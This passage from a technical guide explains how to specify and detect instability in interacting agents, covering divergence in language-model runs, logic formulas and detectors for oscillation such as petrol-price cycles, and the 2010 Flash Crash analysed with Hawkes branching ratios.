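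The experiment also doesn't show that committees are more sensitive than single agents, because it had no matching runs with one agent or with agents who couldn't read one another's messages. Near ties between candidate tokens occur whenever a language model writes text, including when one agent works alone. In a committee, more agents read the changed token, but whether this makes the difference grow faster remains untested.

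The single-model study *Chaos in reason* found much the same mechanism in a small model that reasons step by step. Jaca, Török and Benedek slightly changed the numbers representing the prompt and followed pairs of runs at temperature 0. In about 90% of pairs, both runs at first wrote the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states could shrink. Then one token differed, and the runs separated within a few steps.

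A straight line fits such a jump badly. The slope depends mostly on how many quiet steps the fit includes, and the team concluded that the discreteness of tokens prevents a robust global estimate of the exponent. The exponent's definition is also awkward to apply to text, because a small enough nudge changes no token in a run of fixed length, and any change to the text must be at least one whole token. The team suggests instead recording the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until the two runs first differ. An engineer can measure it without choosing a distance or a range of rounds to fit, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters.

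Their tests also complicate the advice to shorten memory. When each token could draw only on itself, the runs never separated. With a very short window of earlier tokens, they separated almost at once. With a medium window, they didn't separate at all, because the altered prompt left the window before any token changed. With a long window, they separated after a delay. These windows are measured in tokens within one model, and the committees' memory is measured in whole arguments, but an engineer should test several lengths in both cases.

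### Feedback without discrete tokens

If the model never has to choose a token, the jumps disappear and the exponent is easier to define. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, a preprint by a single author, studies such a loop. Inside a language model, every token has its own embedding, which serves as its input form. Jones takes the model's probabilities for the next token, averages the embeddings of all tokens with those probabilities as weights, and feeds the average back as the next input. If eₖ is the embedding of token k and pₖ(x) its probability after input x, the loop is

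F(x) = p₁(x) × e₁ + p₂(x) × e₂ + …

In the smallest model, x is a list of 896 numbers. All the steps are smooth, so calculus gives the response to a small change:

DF = (1/T) × Σ × J

J measures how strongly the network's final internal state responds to its input, and T is the temperature. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings, which is large when the probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. Near ties between tokens therefore increase sensitivity here too, but they shift the average gradually, whereas an ordinary model would jump from one token to another.

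To estimate the exponent, Jones runs a twin at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from the original run and resets it to that distance after every step, keeping its direction. The estimate is the average logarithm of the factor by which the distance grows before each reset. The distance never reaches its ceiling, so the measurement can continue for thousands of steps. This method doesn't work with ordinary text, because the difference between two sentences can't be made arbitrarily small.

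Rounding can still produce a false exponent. If rounding adds noise of relative size σ at each step and the twin starts at a relative distance ε, the measurement gives roughly the larger of λ and

ln(√2 × σ / ε)

With σ = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 10⁻⁹, even a stable loop would appear to have an exponent of 2.65. Increasing ε removes this error without changing a true exponent. Jones traced false positives in early runs of the largest models to a single calculation done at lower precision.

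Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed vector added to the network's internal state. A setting counted as chaotic if its exponent exceeded 0.001 and the loop had no detectable period. In one closely studied region for the smallest model, 30% of settings met this test after a few hundred steps. When Jones followed 192 of them for 100,000 steps, about a quarter eventually began repeating. Chaos of this kind appeared in all three model families tested, in models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

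Nearly identical runs can separate even when the printed text repeats. Along one line of settings, the exponent was positive and the state never repeated in 182 cases. In 65 of those cases, the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps, so a program that read only those tokens would have reported a cycle.

Step 1 of the procedure above requires more than fixing a seed. Jones ran the same loops twice and changed only how many other calculations the graphics processor handled alongside them, which alters the rounding. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. When Jones kept that number fixed, reruns were identical. These runs all used high-precision arithmetic. In a lower-precision format, nearly all loops separated within one or two steps, including the repeating ones.

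Jones also connected two copies of the loop, so that each received a share c of the other's output and kept 1 − c of its own. For c below one half, theory predicts that a small difference between them grows at a rate of

λ + ln(1 − 2c)

For a loop with an exponent of 0.098, a share of 5% gives a predicted rate of −0.007, so the difference should slowly shrink. Measured rates for three loops were within 0.051 of the prediction. Some pairs still failed to synchronise or settled into a different pattern, depending on how they started and how long they ran. Connecting two systems can reduce separation, at least when they are identical and the link only averages their outputs.

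Jones's map differs from ordinary text generation, in which a chatbot selects one token, adds it to a growing context and reads that whole context before the next step. The map never selects a token, and its only inputs are a fixed prompt and one averaged vector, which each step replaces. At very low temperatures it approaches a model whose next token depends only on the last one, and such a model must eventually repeat itself because it has finitely many tokens. Jones doesn't claim that ordinary generation is chaotic in this sense. The results are most relevant to newer inference methods that feed continuous outputs back into the model. The study's code, which AI agents wrote and ran, is public, so other researchers can check it.

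### Chaos among learning agents

Chaos can arise between agents that follow simple rules and use no language model. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer simulated two players who gradually learned from their payoffs in versions of rock-paper-scissors with slightly altered rewards for ties. Some runs were chaotic, even in games where one player's gain was always the other's loss.

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved a related result for a standard learning rule. Each player keeps a running total of what every option would have earned and chooses options with probabilities proportional to

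exp(ε × total)

where ε is the step size. One of their examples is Matching Pennies, in which two players choose heads or tails and one wins if the choices match, the other if they don't. The proof follows a small region of possible starting totals and shows that its volume grows exponentially, so some of the runs inside it must separate. The time a small difference takes to double is at most of order 1/ε², which means that slower learning can delay the separation considerably.

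The players' average behaviour nonetheless approaches the equilibrium of the game, so an observer could predict the long-run averages but not what either player will prefer on a given day. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied random games with many possible actions and found that the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

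### When separation is a failure

Unpredictable play can be harmless in a game like rock-paper-scissors. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that the chaotic learners Sato and colleagues studied still achieve their best possible average payoff in the zero-sum case. The paper contrasts them with learners who have strongly aligned interests and share a common resource. Nearly identical runs separate in both groups, but the second group's chaos leads to lasting miscoordination and waste, and they do worse than at equilibrium even on average.

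Separation is a failure when the outcome depends on something that shouldn't affect it. A committee advising on health policy shouldn't change its recommendation because somebody turned a paragraph into a list. Different wording is harmless if the recommendation stays the same and nobody relies on the exact arguments. Agents asked for ten different slogans may produce a different set in each run.

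The exponent can't make this distinction. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Jones found that a model's ordinary answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate for prompts that made its continuous loop chaotic, but the gap vanished after accounting for problem difficulty. A negative exponent also doesn't guarantee a consistent outcome. At one setting, the loop repeated "is it" from one start and "The existence" from another, and nearby runs converged in both cases. Runs from almost identical starts can end far apart if the starts lie on opposite sides of the boundary between such patterns.

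A specification should therefore compare outcomes directly and use the exponent to explain how the differences arise. It has to state which changes shouldn't matter, which outcome to compare and in which round. For the health committee, it could require that at least 19 of 20 reworded versions lead to the same recommendation after round 20. No single trace can violate this condition, because it concerns a group of runs. Even if all 20 versions agree and are a random sample of possible rewordings, up to 14% of all rewordings could still lead to a different recommendation, at the 95% confidence level.

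## Writing sustained oscillation as a condition

Measuring separation takes at least two runs, but an oscillation is visible in one. People recognise it easily on a chart, which hides how much a program needs to know before it can do the same. A definition has to fix six things:

- What counts as a reversal. A reading higher than both its neighbours is the obvious candidate, but a price that stays at its top value for two readings has no such reading.
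- The smallest swing that matters. A price that alternates between $10.00 and $10.01 oscillates, but probably nobody cares.
- The number of cycles. A shop that holds one sale lowers its price and raises it again.
- Whether the swings may shrink. A loop with an eigenvalue of −0.8 overshoots after every disturbance and then settles, which is often acceptable.
- How regular the period must be. Agents that act on a timer repeat at fixed intervals, while agents that wait for one another may not.
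- How long to watch. If the definition asks for three cycles and the trace covers 90 days, no cycle longer than 30 days can qualify.

### Comparing a value with an earlier one

Plain signal temporal logic (STL) compares values with constants that the engineer chooses in advance. This is enough when the range is known. In the undercutting cycle built from Hillenbrand and colleagues' rules, one seller's price goes 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 9, 7, 5, 3 and starts again. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", this condition describes it:

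G[0,T]( F[0,4] x ≥ 9 ∧ F[0,4] x ≤ 3 )

The condition requires that at every round up to T, the price will be at least 9 within four rounds and at most 3 within four rounds. Because these thresholds are fixed, the same cycle would fail if both sellers charged $10 more throughout. The condition also doesn't distinguish growing swings from shrinking ones. A quantity that swings around 6 passes whether its swings shrink from 100 to 10 during the run or grow from 10 to 100.

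An engineer could describe one particular damped oscillation in STL by listing the value at every turning point. Dluhoš, Brim and Šafránek (2012), in *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics*, show a curve that would need 15 such values, and the resulting formula would fit only that curve. They therefore add a freeze operator, which stores the current value so that the rest of the formula can compare later values with it. They call the extended language STL*. With x∗ for the stored value and x for the current one, their formula for damped oscillation is

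G[0,60]( F[0,10] ∗[ G[1,10] x∗ ≥ x + c ] ∧ F[0,10] ∗[ G[1,10] x∗ ≤ x − c ] )

From every moment between 0 and 60, the signal must reach, within the next 10 time units, a value at least c above all its values 1 to 10 units later. Within the same 10 units, it must also reach a value at least c below all its values 1 to 10 units later. Dluhoš and colleagues conclude that the signal stays between a falling upper curve and a rising lower one.

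The formula can misclassify a steady cycle, though. Suppose a price falls by 1 each round from 11 to 1, jumps back to 11, and repeats forever. Each peak comes 11 rounds after the last, just outside the window the formula checks, so the formula counts this steady cycle as damped for c = 1. Changing both inner windows from [1,10] to [1,11] fixes this.

A fixed c also makes the formula reject a textbook case of damping. In a linear loop, swings usually shrink by a constant fraction, so the drop from one peak to the next eventually becomes smaller than c. For swings around zero, an engineer could instead require 0.9 × x∗ ≥ x at the peaks and 0.9 × x∗ ≤ x at the troughs.

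For sustained oscillation, the same operator gives a simpler condition, where a is the smallest swing that matters and p is the longest acceptable wait:

G[0,T]( F[0,p] ∗[ F[0,p] x ≤ x∗ − a ] ∧ F[0,p] ∗[ F[0,p] x ≥ x∗ + a ] )

The condition requires that, from every moment up to T, a fall of at least a and a rise of at least a each start within p rounds and finish within another p. It does not depend on the price level, and it fails once the swings become smaller than a. It does not require the swings to be regular, so random noise larger than a also passes. The trace must run to T + 2p because the last checks need data up to that point.

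The 2012 version of STL* stores only one value at a time, because each new freeze overwrites the last. Testing whether one swing is smaller than the previous one requires more than one stored value, since each swing is a difference between two values. A later version numbers the stored values so that a formula can use several. Even with only one stored value, the monitor has to check every pair of a current and a stored time, so a trace with 1,000 intervals gives a million combinations.

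### Ready-made definitions

Engineers who write requirements for satellites or cars rarely want to build such formulas from scratch. In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues sort the conditions these engineers need into a taxonomy. The main types are limits on a signal's value, signal shapes (spikes and oscillations), and relationships between signals. They compared STL, STL* and signal first-order logic. Only the last, which lets a formula refer directly to any number of times and values, could express every type.

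*Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* (Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues, 2022) uses a specification language based on that taxonomy. Its formula for an oscillation requires a maximum, then a minimum, then another maximum, although the explanation beside the formula has a maximum between two minima. The engineer can limit the period, measured between the two maxima, and the peak-to-peak size of both the fall and the rise.

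One dip and recovery therefore counts as an oscillation, and the shop with a single sale would qualify. The definition doesn't require further cycles or restrict how their sizes change. An engineer could require repetition by specifying an oscillation of a minimum size in rounds 0 to 20, another in rounds 20 to 40, and so on. The swings could still shrink, but not below that minimum.

*ST-Lib* (Kapinski, Jin and colleagues, 2016) is a similar library for car control software. Each template specifies a characteristic signal shape, with numbers the designer can adjust. Designers can use the templates to classify behaviour or to find the worst-case numbers a model can produce. For an oscillating loop, a result such as "the largest swing found was $40" would be more useful than a plain "yes".

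### Four detectors

Counting reversals is the easiest method, but noise makes the count unreliable. In a series of independent random values, a reading is higher than both its neighbours or lower than both two thirds of the time, so 90 readings contain about 59 reversals. One remedy is to count a reversal only after the value has moved by at least h from its last extreme. With h = 2, the series 10, 9, 9.5, 8, 6, 6.5, 5, 9 has one reversal, at 5, instead of five. A short trace may contain too few reversals to count, and missing readings can hide some.

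The ratio of successive peaks shows whether swings are shrinking. If one peak is a above the centre and the next is b above it, then

δ = ln(a / b) and ζ = δ / √(4π² + δ²)

The damping ratio ζ is zero when swings stay the same size, positive when they shrink and negative when they grow. In the warehouse example, where delay caused the oscillation, an agent that removes 90% of the surplus shown in day-old data produces swings in which each peak is 72% as high as the one before. This corresponds to a ζ of about 0.05.

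This method is unreliable with only two peaks. If each measurement has an error of 10%, the ratio has an error of about 14%, too much to distinguish 0.9 from 1. Noise also keeps measured peaks from shrinking below a certain size, so a damped oscillation can appear sustained. Sparse readings miss the tops of peaks. With six evenly spaced readings per cycle of a smooth wave, the highest reading can be 13% too low.

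Autocorrelation compares the trace with a copy of itself shifted by L rounds:

r(L) = Σ (x(t) − m) × (x(t + L) − m) / Σ (x(t) − m)²

Here m is the average, and a high r(L) suggests a cycle of length L. In short traces, the shift leaves few pairs to compare. For the website agents' waiting times, which alternated between 30 and 60 seconds for six rounds, r(2) is only 0.67 although the cycle is perfect. In 25 random readings, correlations can reach about 0.4 by chance, and a program that tries many values of L will often find one that high. If the readings are unevenly spaced, a shift of L readings no longer corresponds to a fixed length of time.

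The frequency spectrum measures how closely the trace matches waves of each frequency f:

P(f) = |Σ gₙ × e^(−2πi f tₙ)|² / N

where gₙ is the reading at time tₙ, minus the average, and N is the number of readings. A tall peak indicates a regular cycle. Eight readings can't reliably separate a period of four rounds from one of five, and noise can produce a tall peak in a short trace. Cycles of varying length spread the peak over several frequencies. For unevenly spaced readings, astronomers use the Lomb–Scargle periodogram, as Holt, Igami and Scheidegger explain in *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021). It fits a wave at each frequency using the actual times.

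The table shows the four methods applied to traces of 16 rounds. The first three traces have a period of four rounds, and the growing trace is the damped one in reverse.

| Trace | Reversals | Next peak ÷ last peak | r(4) | Largest share of variation at one frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 7 | 1 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Damped | 7 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 65% |
| Growing | 7 | 2 | 0.49 | 65% |
| Random values | About 9 | Varies | Usually within ±0.5 | About a third |

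Only the peak ratio distinguishes the damped trace from the growing one. Reversing a trace in time never changes its autocorrelation or spectrum, so no threshold on either can tell the two apart. Computing the spectrum in a moving window helps, because its peak rises or falls over time. *Logical Signal Processing* (Basnet and Abbas, 2020) mentions Time-Frequency Logic, a variant of STL for such conditions. It can express, for example, that the strength at a given frequency exceeds 5 for the next three time units.

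All four methods can also find a cycle that doesn't exist. Suppose a price falls by $1 a minute from $10 to $1, jumps back to $10 and repeats every ten minutes. A logger reads it every nine minutes:

| Minute | 0 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 45 | 54 | 63 | 72 | 81 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Because of aliasing, the log shows a 90-minute cycle of slow rises and sudden drops, with both the period and the direction wrong. Holt and colleagues advise reading prices at intervals shorter than the suspected cycle, but a nine-minute interval meets that rule and still produces this error. The interval has to be less than half the period even for a smooth wave, and sudden jumps need more frequent readings. Changing the interval is a quick way to check for aliasing. Reading this price every eight minutes would give an apparent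 period of 40 minutes instead of 90, so neither figure could be trusted.

### Price cycles at petrol stations

Petrol prices are a large real-world test of cycle detectors. In many countries they follow what economists call Edgeworth cycles. In Maskin and Tirole's 1988 model, two firms take turns setting prices. They undercut each other to gain customers until the price war becomes too costly and one firm raises its price. The other follows and the undercutting starts again, which produces many small cuts and a few large rises.

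The model's cycles vary in length. If one firm always raised its price first, the other would wait for it, so in equilibrium the rises come at random times. The rule-based sellers in Hillenbrand and colleagues' market jump at a fixed price, so their cycles repeat exactly. A detector tuned on such rules might miss firms that behave like those in the model.

Holt and colleagues collected prices from petrol stations in Western Australia, New South Wales and Germany and subtracted wholesale prices. They divided the data into station-quarters, each with about 90 daily values for one station. Students then labelled charts of almost 70,000 station-quarters as "cycling", "maybe cycling" or "not cycling". In Western Australia, two students agreed on a common set of labels. Elsewhere, three students labelled each chart separately, and a chart counted as cycling only if all three labelled it that way.

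The study compares ten detectors. Three older ones test only for asymmetry, such as a negative median daily change, which a price that falls steadily and never recovers also has. A fourth counts large price rises. The other six include two spectral methods, a count of how often a smoothed price crosses its average, and machine-learning models. Holt and colleagues chose each detector's settings on 80% of the labelled data and tested it on the rest, repeating this 101 times with different splits.

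The first three columns of numbers show how often selected detectors agreed with the students. The last column shows how much higher the average margin (retail price minus wholesale price) was in German station-quarters with cycling than in those without.

| Method | Western Australia | New South Wales | Germany | German margin difference, euro cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' labels | – | – | – | −0.47 |
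| Most common answer every time | 61.1% | 71.0% | 60.4% | – |
| Negative median change | 89.3% | 71.0% | 60.5% | +1.21 |
| Enough large rises | 90.2% | 81.6% | 65.4% | +0.35 |
| Peak in Fourier spectrum | 90.1% | 80.7% | 60.5% | +15.65 (not significant) |
| Crossings of the average | 85.5% | 73.9% | 71.3% | −0.46 |
| Neural network combining eight methods | 99.3% | 90.3% | 79.6% | −0.50 |

In Western Australia, where cycles are regular and clearly asymmetric, nearly every detector works. In Germany, the median-change and Fourier detectors do no better than labeling every station-quarter "not cycling", and both gave almost all of them that label. The Fourier detector flagged only seven of 35,685 station-quarters as cycling.

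The choice of detector can reverse the economic conclusion. By the students' labels, German stations had lower margins when their prices cycled. Counting large rises gives the opposite result, and the difference is statistically significant. Holt and colleagues explain that this detector is more likely to classify volatile prices as cycling. Volatile prices tend to accompany higher margins, but many in Germany have no repeating pattern. In New South Wales, counting crossings produces the reverse error, changing a positive margin difference of 1.27 Australian cents to a negative one of 1.90.

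The students' judgments don't prove that a cycle exists. For 38% of the German charts, the three students disagreed about whether there was a cycle, so a detector that agrees with their labels 80% of the time may be close to the best anyone could expect. Holt and colleagues defend the labels because no agreed mathematical definition exists and because price cycles become a public issue when people notice them. The second reason is weaker for automated agents, whose oscillations may do damage that nobody sees on a chart.

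A 2023 version of *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* also ran the trained detectors on simulated noise, sine waves and Edgeworth cycles. The spectral methods did best on this data, while the asymmetry tests, the count of large rises and the count of crossings missed most cycles or misclassified noise as cycles. The count of crossings has trouble with noise because ninety independent random values cross their average about 44 times, and the version trained on German data needs only 25 crossings to report a cycle. A detector that performs well on simulated agents may therefore fail on real ones, and vice versa.

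Collecting labels for the system in question needn't cost much. The simpler detectors came close to their best accuracy with a few dozen labelled charts, while the neural networks needed several hundred, which cost a few hundred dollars. Holt and colleagues recommend labelling 100 random cases, trying a simple detector and moving to a more complex one only if the results are poor. They also suggest testing for repetition before asymmetry.

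### Repeated states

Agents that change settings, cast votes or edit files often move between separate states, so a program can look for exact repetition instead of measuring waves. After each round, it computes a hash of the shared state, a short code that is always the same for identical data, and stores it with the round number. If the code from round 12 reappears in round 15, the program compares the full states, because different data can occasionally produce the same code. If the states match, the three rounds are a candidate cycle. A match between consecutive rounds only means that the state didn't change.

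Under two conditions, one match proves that the cycle will continue forever. The recorded state must include everything that affects the next round, and the agents must always respond to the same state in the same way. If F is the rule that turns each state into the next, then

s(12) = s(15) implies F(s(12)) = F(s(15)), so s(13) = s(16)

and the same step applies to every later round. This avoids the problem of finite logs, since a short trace is enough to prove endless repetition.

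The proof fails if the state omits a variable. The website agents' waiting time returned to 30 seconds every second round, but the number of tickets kept doubling, so their full state never repeated. A hidden counter that stops the agents after 50 turns would end the apparent cycle. An outside event, such as a new customer request, can also end it.

Randomness weakens the result too. If the agents have a 5% chance of leaving the cycle on each pass, they will complete about 20 passes on average. Language models' outputs may vary even at temperature 0, as the reruns by Shimao and colleagues showed, so a match can't prove that their exchange will never end.

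Language-model agents usually read each new message as part of their next input, so their full state grows every round and can't repeat until the software shortens that text. Recording only part of the state makes matches possible, but those matches no longer prove anything. Timestamps and message numbers also prevent the full state of ordinary software from repeating, but an engineer can safely leave them out if no agent uses them.

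Exact matching misses reworded messages even when the program checks one message at a time. "I've restored the 60-second timeout" and "The timeout is back to 60 seconds" describe the same action but have different hashes. Two agents could repeatedly undo each other's changes without ever producing the same message twice. Embeddings can recognise such paraphrases, but they also match texts that differ only in an important number, much as they failed to distinguish different companies' price histories in George and colleagues' tests.

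Hashing what the agents did is usually better. For the website agents, the hash could cover the waiting time, the open tickets and the last tool call with its arguments, but not the explanations. Because the hash still omits part of the state, the program should require several repetitions before it reports a cycle, and it should track quantities such as the ticket count separately.

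## Measuring self-triggered activity in algorithmic trading

Trading algorithms can trigger one another without repeating a state or oscillating regularly, if each trade makes further trades more likely. To detect this, an analyst has to estimate how much of the activity was a response to earlier activity. The "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 shows why counting trades isn't enough.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

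On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* reconstructs the events, and was written by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The fall began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index.

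By 2:30 pm Eastern time, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and it finished in about 20 minutes. When the company had sold a similar amount before, using some manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

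Among the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold small positions for short periods. The rest happened quickly:

- From 2:41 to 2:44, the E-mini fell by about 3%. High-frequency traders had built up a net position of about 3,300 contracts, and they now sold about 2,000.
- From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they rapidly bought and resold contracts among themselves, and the price fell another 1.7%. Waiting buy orders dropped to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.
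- At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were almost back to their level before the fall.

Duffy (2010) testified to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange that, just before the pause, the price dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. On the three previous days, the market had traded that many contracts every 11 seconds on average.

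### Two variables, two verdicts

The regulators' figures show how far trading volume can come apart from net positions (contracts bought minus contracts sold):

| Trader and period | Contracts traded | Change in net position |
|---|---|---|
| Sell program, 2:32 to 2:51 | 75,000 | −75,000 |
| High-frequency traders, 2:41 to 2:44 | Nearly 140,000 | About −2,000 |
| High-frequency traders, 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Over 27,000 | About +200 |

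In the last of these periods, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings. They accounted for 49% of the volume. The whole market traded about 3,900 contracts a second, some 40 times the average of the previous three days.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded often and held small positions. The group's net position stayed within about 4,000 contracts of zero on all four days. A 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* says that nobody could tell from a chart of these positions which day was the crash if the dates and prices were removed. Yet the market's volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times as high as earlier that day.

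A growth test on volume would therefore have raised an alarm, but the same test on high-frequency traders' net positions would not have. Neither variable measures the harm directly. Prices collapsed because too few buy orders were left, and the value of waiting buy orders had more than halved before the sell program started. An engineer who could monitor only one variable besides the price should probably have monitored that value.

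Volume still mattered because the sell program reacted to it. Suppose each contract it sold led to k contracts of trading in the next minute, including resales. The program would respond by selling 0.09k more contracts, so the loop gain is 0.09k. If the program's sales caused no trading beyond themselves, k would be 1 and the gain would be 0.09. At k = 12, the gain would exceed 1, and the program would keep selling faster until it had nothing left to sell. We can't determine k from a trading log alone, because the log doesn't record why anyone traded.

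### Competing explanations

The regulators concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a market already under stress, especially if the algorithm ignores price. Between 2:32 and 2:45, among traders who were building up or reducing lasting positions, sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net and buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold about 35,000 of the 80,000, which was more than enough to account for the gap of roughly 30,000. The crash might still have happened without the program, because other people's orders also depended on the falling price.

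The timing of the sales also complicates the explanation. Before the pause, the program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute. Afterward, it sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. So heavy selling was not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return, though it has an interest in that conclusion.

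The 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* says that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last contracts available at the best price before slower traders could. The later version claims only that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. To test this, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the group's position changes in each second with price changes in that second and the previous 20. Only one of the estimated relationships differed significantly during the fall.

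The high-frequency traders could still have contributed to the feedback even if their trading pattern didn't change. When few buy orders are waiting, a sale of the same size moves the price further, and other programs react to that larger move. The loop gain can therefore rise while every agent follows its usual rule.

Other explanations concern the links between markets. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy where a price is low and sell where it is high, which brings buyers from one market into another. According to their summary for INSEAD Knowledge, the shares whose prices first stopped matching across trading venues were also the first to crash. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* likewise finds that the extreme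 prices are partly explained by trading being split among many venues. In 2015, US authorities alleged that Navinder Sarao, a London trader who placed large orders he intended to cancel, had also contributed to the crash, but how much his orders mattered is disputed.

These accounts can't all be tested independently. The regulators based part of their narrative on an early draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. The trading records are also confidential.

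### The branching ratio

Instead of asking what each trader intended, an analyst can estimate how many events the average event sets off. The usual model is the Hawkes process, in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. At time t, the expected number of events per second is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

The background rate μ is the rate of events that come from outside. The sum runs over all past events, and the kernel φ gives how much an event at time tᵢ adds to the event rate after a delay of t − tᵢ. The area under the kernel is the branching ratio n.

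Each background event starts a family. It directly triggers n events on average, these trigger n² more, and so on, so the average family size is

S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + …

Multiplying S by n gives the same sum without the 1. Hence S − nS = 1, and

S = 1 / (1 − n)

as long as n is below 1. In this model, the share of all events that comes from outside is 1 − n.

| Branching ratio | Average family | Standard deviation of family size | Families with only one event |
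|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% |

Family sizes vary widely around the average. At n = 0.99, more than a third of families end with their first event, while a few contain thousands of events. A short log could easily contain none of the large families.

At n = 1, the formula no longer gives a finite number. The nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux was roughly at n = 1, since each message triggered one reply. Above 1, a family can either die out or grow forever. At n = 1.1, about 82% of families die out, so a system can pass many tests before a disturbance sets off a runaway.

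With several types of event, a table of branching ratios replaces the single number, and families of events die out when the table's spectral radius is below 1. Suppose each small price drop triggers an average of 0.5 more drops and 0.6 forced sales, and each forced sale triggers an average of 0.7 drops and 0.2 more forced sales. Every entry is below 1, but the spectral radius is 1.015. An analyst who checked only how many drops each drop triggers and how many sales each sale triggers would find 0.5 and 0.2, and miss the runaway feedback between drops and sales.

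### Are markets close to the critical point?

Filimonov and Sornette, in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), fitted a Hawkes process to price changes in the E-mini from 1998 to 2010. They used windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, moved forward five minutes at a time. Over the day, the background rate followed a U-shape, highest near the open and the close, while the branching ratio stayed roughly level. Over the years, the ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 on. They attributed changes in the ratio's pattern to the evolution of trading algorithms.

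Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disagreed in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013). They studied the same contract but allowed events to have effects over much longer periods. Their kernel fell roughly as the delay to the power −1.15 for delays of up to about 1,000 seconds, and faster after that. Its area was close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. On this account, the market had been close to the critical point all along and automation did not bring it there, though reactions did become faster.

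Long memory of this kind can make estimates from short windows too low. In a simple kernel with an exponent of −1.15 and a time scale of one millisecond, 14% of direct responses arrive more than ten minutes after the event that triggered them. A model fitted to a ten-minute window can't connect these pairs, so it attributes the later events to the background.

Longer windows have the opposite problem, since the background rate may change in the meantime. A shortcut from *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) makes this easy to see. An analyst counts the events in many windows of equal length and calculates

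n ≈ 1 − √(mean of the counts / variance of the counts)

If events are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the variance of their counts equals the mean, which gives n = 0. Families of triggered events raise the variance above the mean. If the counting windows are long enough to contain whole families, the variance is 1/(1 − n)² times the mean.

But a changing background makes counts uneven too. Suppose events are completely independent, so that n is really 0, but their rate switches between 5 a minute on quiet days and 15 a minute on busy ones. With equal numbers of quiet and busy days, the formula gives:

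| Length of window | Mean count | Variance | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 35 | 0.47 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 2,600 | 0.80 |
| 100 minutes | 1,000 | 251,000 | 0.94 |

The estimate approaches 1 even though no event triggers another. Real long memory also makes the estimate rise with the length of the window, so we can't tell from the rise which explanation is right.

Filimonov and Sornette made this objection in their reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2015). They generated independent events with occasional changes of rate, fitted a Hawkes process with long memory to them, and obtained branching ratios near 1. They also pointed out that time stamps are poor because exchanges send messages in packets, so separate events can appear simultaneous, which looks like instant triggering. They concluded that the evidence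 didn't support a market permanently near n = 1, and stood by their own lower figures.

In *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019) let the background rate vary over time. They chose how flexible to make it using a statistical criterion that rewards a closer fit and penalises extra parameters. With this correction, they strongly rejected n = 1 for the markets they studied.

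Their method addresses the most serious objection to the near-critical estimates, but a flexible background can also absorb real feedback. At the extreme, a background with a spike at every event would account for the whole log and leave n = 0. The criterion guards against this but doesn't rule out milder errors. The evidence supports substantial self-triggering and gives good reason to doubt that n is exactly 1, but it doesn't establish how far n is from 1. Small errors in n matter here because the average family size is 10 events at n = 0.90 and 100 at n = 0.99.

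### Forced-sale cascades

In some markets, the triggering rules are known in advance. A trader who borrows to buy an asset must keep enough collateral with the exchange or lender. If the price falls too far, software sells the position automatically. The sale pushes the price down further and may trigger other forced sales, a process called a liquidation cascade.

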